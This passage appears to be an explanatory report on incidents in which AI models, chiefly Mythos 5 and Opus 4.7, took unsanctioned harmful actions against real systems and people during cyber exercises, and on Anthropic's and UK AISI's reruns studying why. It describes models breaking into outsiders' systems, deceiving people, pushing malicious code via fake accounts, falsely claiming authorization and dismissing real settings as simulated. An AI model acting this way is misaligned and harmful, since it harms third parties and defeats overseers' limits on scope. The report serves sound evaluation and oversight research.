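This is not much of a contradiction, because a model can sincerely say "I would stop if this were real", decide that it isn't real, and continue. An honest answer to the hypothetical question therefore offers little protection when the same model also judges, with a bias, whether the situation is real. An evaluator who had only the 225 answers would have badly overestimated how often the model would stop.

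The model often abandoned its task when it was allowed to. When Anthropic added an instruction that let it end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. At the later stage, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. The lack of a permitted way to quit probably contributed to the incident. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work. Anthropic has not yet rerun that transcript.

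### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7's reasoning described the target as a real website with real users, so there is no need to ask what the model would have done had it known the target was real. It assumed the company had agreed to take part, because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's and its site was reachable from the exercise.

Anthropic edited this transcript in three ways. The model engaged with the site in 69% of runs without the edits, and a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed that (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model read without changing anything. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

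The model raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission. The second question seems to have made it look for a reason it had never needed to give. The counterfactual that matters therefore differs between the incidents, because Opus 4.7 responded to whether it had permission, while the research model responded to whether the target was real.

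### Other models at the same points

As the critics had suggested, Anthropic also had other models take the next turn from the point where each original model had gone wrong. The table gives the approximate share of runs in which the model did not proceed.

| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
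| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The two newer models mostly do better, but the comparison favors them. Anthropic chose these points because the original model had misbehaved there. A model that was equally reckless overall, but in different situations, would also tend to look safer at these points. The newer models were also continuing the original model's work, and only for one turn. Anthropic acknowledges that the reruns are therefore an unreliable guide to how often the newer models would cause such an incident themselves.

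### Recreating the situation from the start

To avoid using transcripts that the tested model had not produced, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran each model from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

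These figures show that Mythos 5 was unusual, but not that models were steadily improving, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, had rates of 21% and 22%. Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than a fixed test would give, since an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior. It also doesn't know how often real use involves an impossible task with unclear limits.

A deeper difficulty is that every harmful run included a claim that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest it accepted that the systems were real but said that the people were bots. In the simulation, these claims were correct. If a model does severe harm only after deciding that its surroundings are fake, then

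$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\Pr(\text{decides it is fake})\times\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{decides it is fake}).$$

Suppose a model decides that a simulation is fake in 66% of runs and does harm in half of those. The re-creation would measure a 33% rate of harm, however often the model mistakes real settings for fake ones. If it makes that mistake only 2% of the time, its rate of harm in reality would be 1%, but if it does so 60% of the time, the rate would be 30%.

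The incidents provide some evidence about the missing figure. In 75% of replays, the research model decided that the real internet was fake, after its instructions had wrongly said it had no internet access. Anthropic points out that many training environments are simulations, which may make models more likely to reach that conclusion when they are unsure. Anthropic has no comparable figure for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 in a real setting, and getting one would risk another incident.

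### Reruns by the UK AI Security Institute

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

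*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's reruns of the most serious case, in which the model targeted a software maintainer. AISI edited the summary that the model received after compaction, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. It took about four additions for Mythos 5 to say more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When AISI also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

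This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line was enough. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result and followed the model for a few turns. Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of past work and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Both results make sense if a statement affects the model less as it keeps working, as happened with the scope reminder. But the two incidents also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

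Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5. A seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, which may be part of why it didn't attack.

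XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognize tests. One Anthropic experiment supports the training explanation. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it on more exercises that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 10, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That comparison also took place in simulations, so it can't rule out that the extra training partly taught the model to recognize tests.

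Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models have also said this in real settings. Anthropic is more cautious about what its simulated results imply for reality. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to excuse a model that would make the same claim in a real setting or to blame one that correctly recognized a harmless exercise.

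### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can compare Anthropic's account with what the model wrote. It has withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR.

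METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August risk report and did not examine the reruns.
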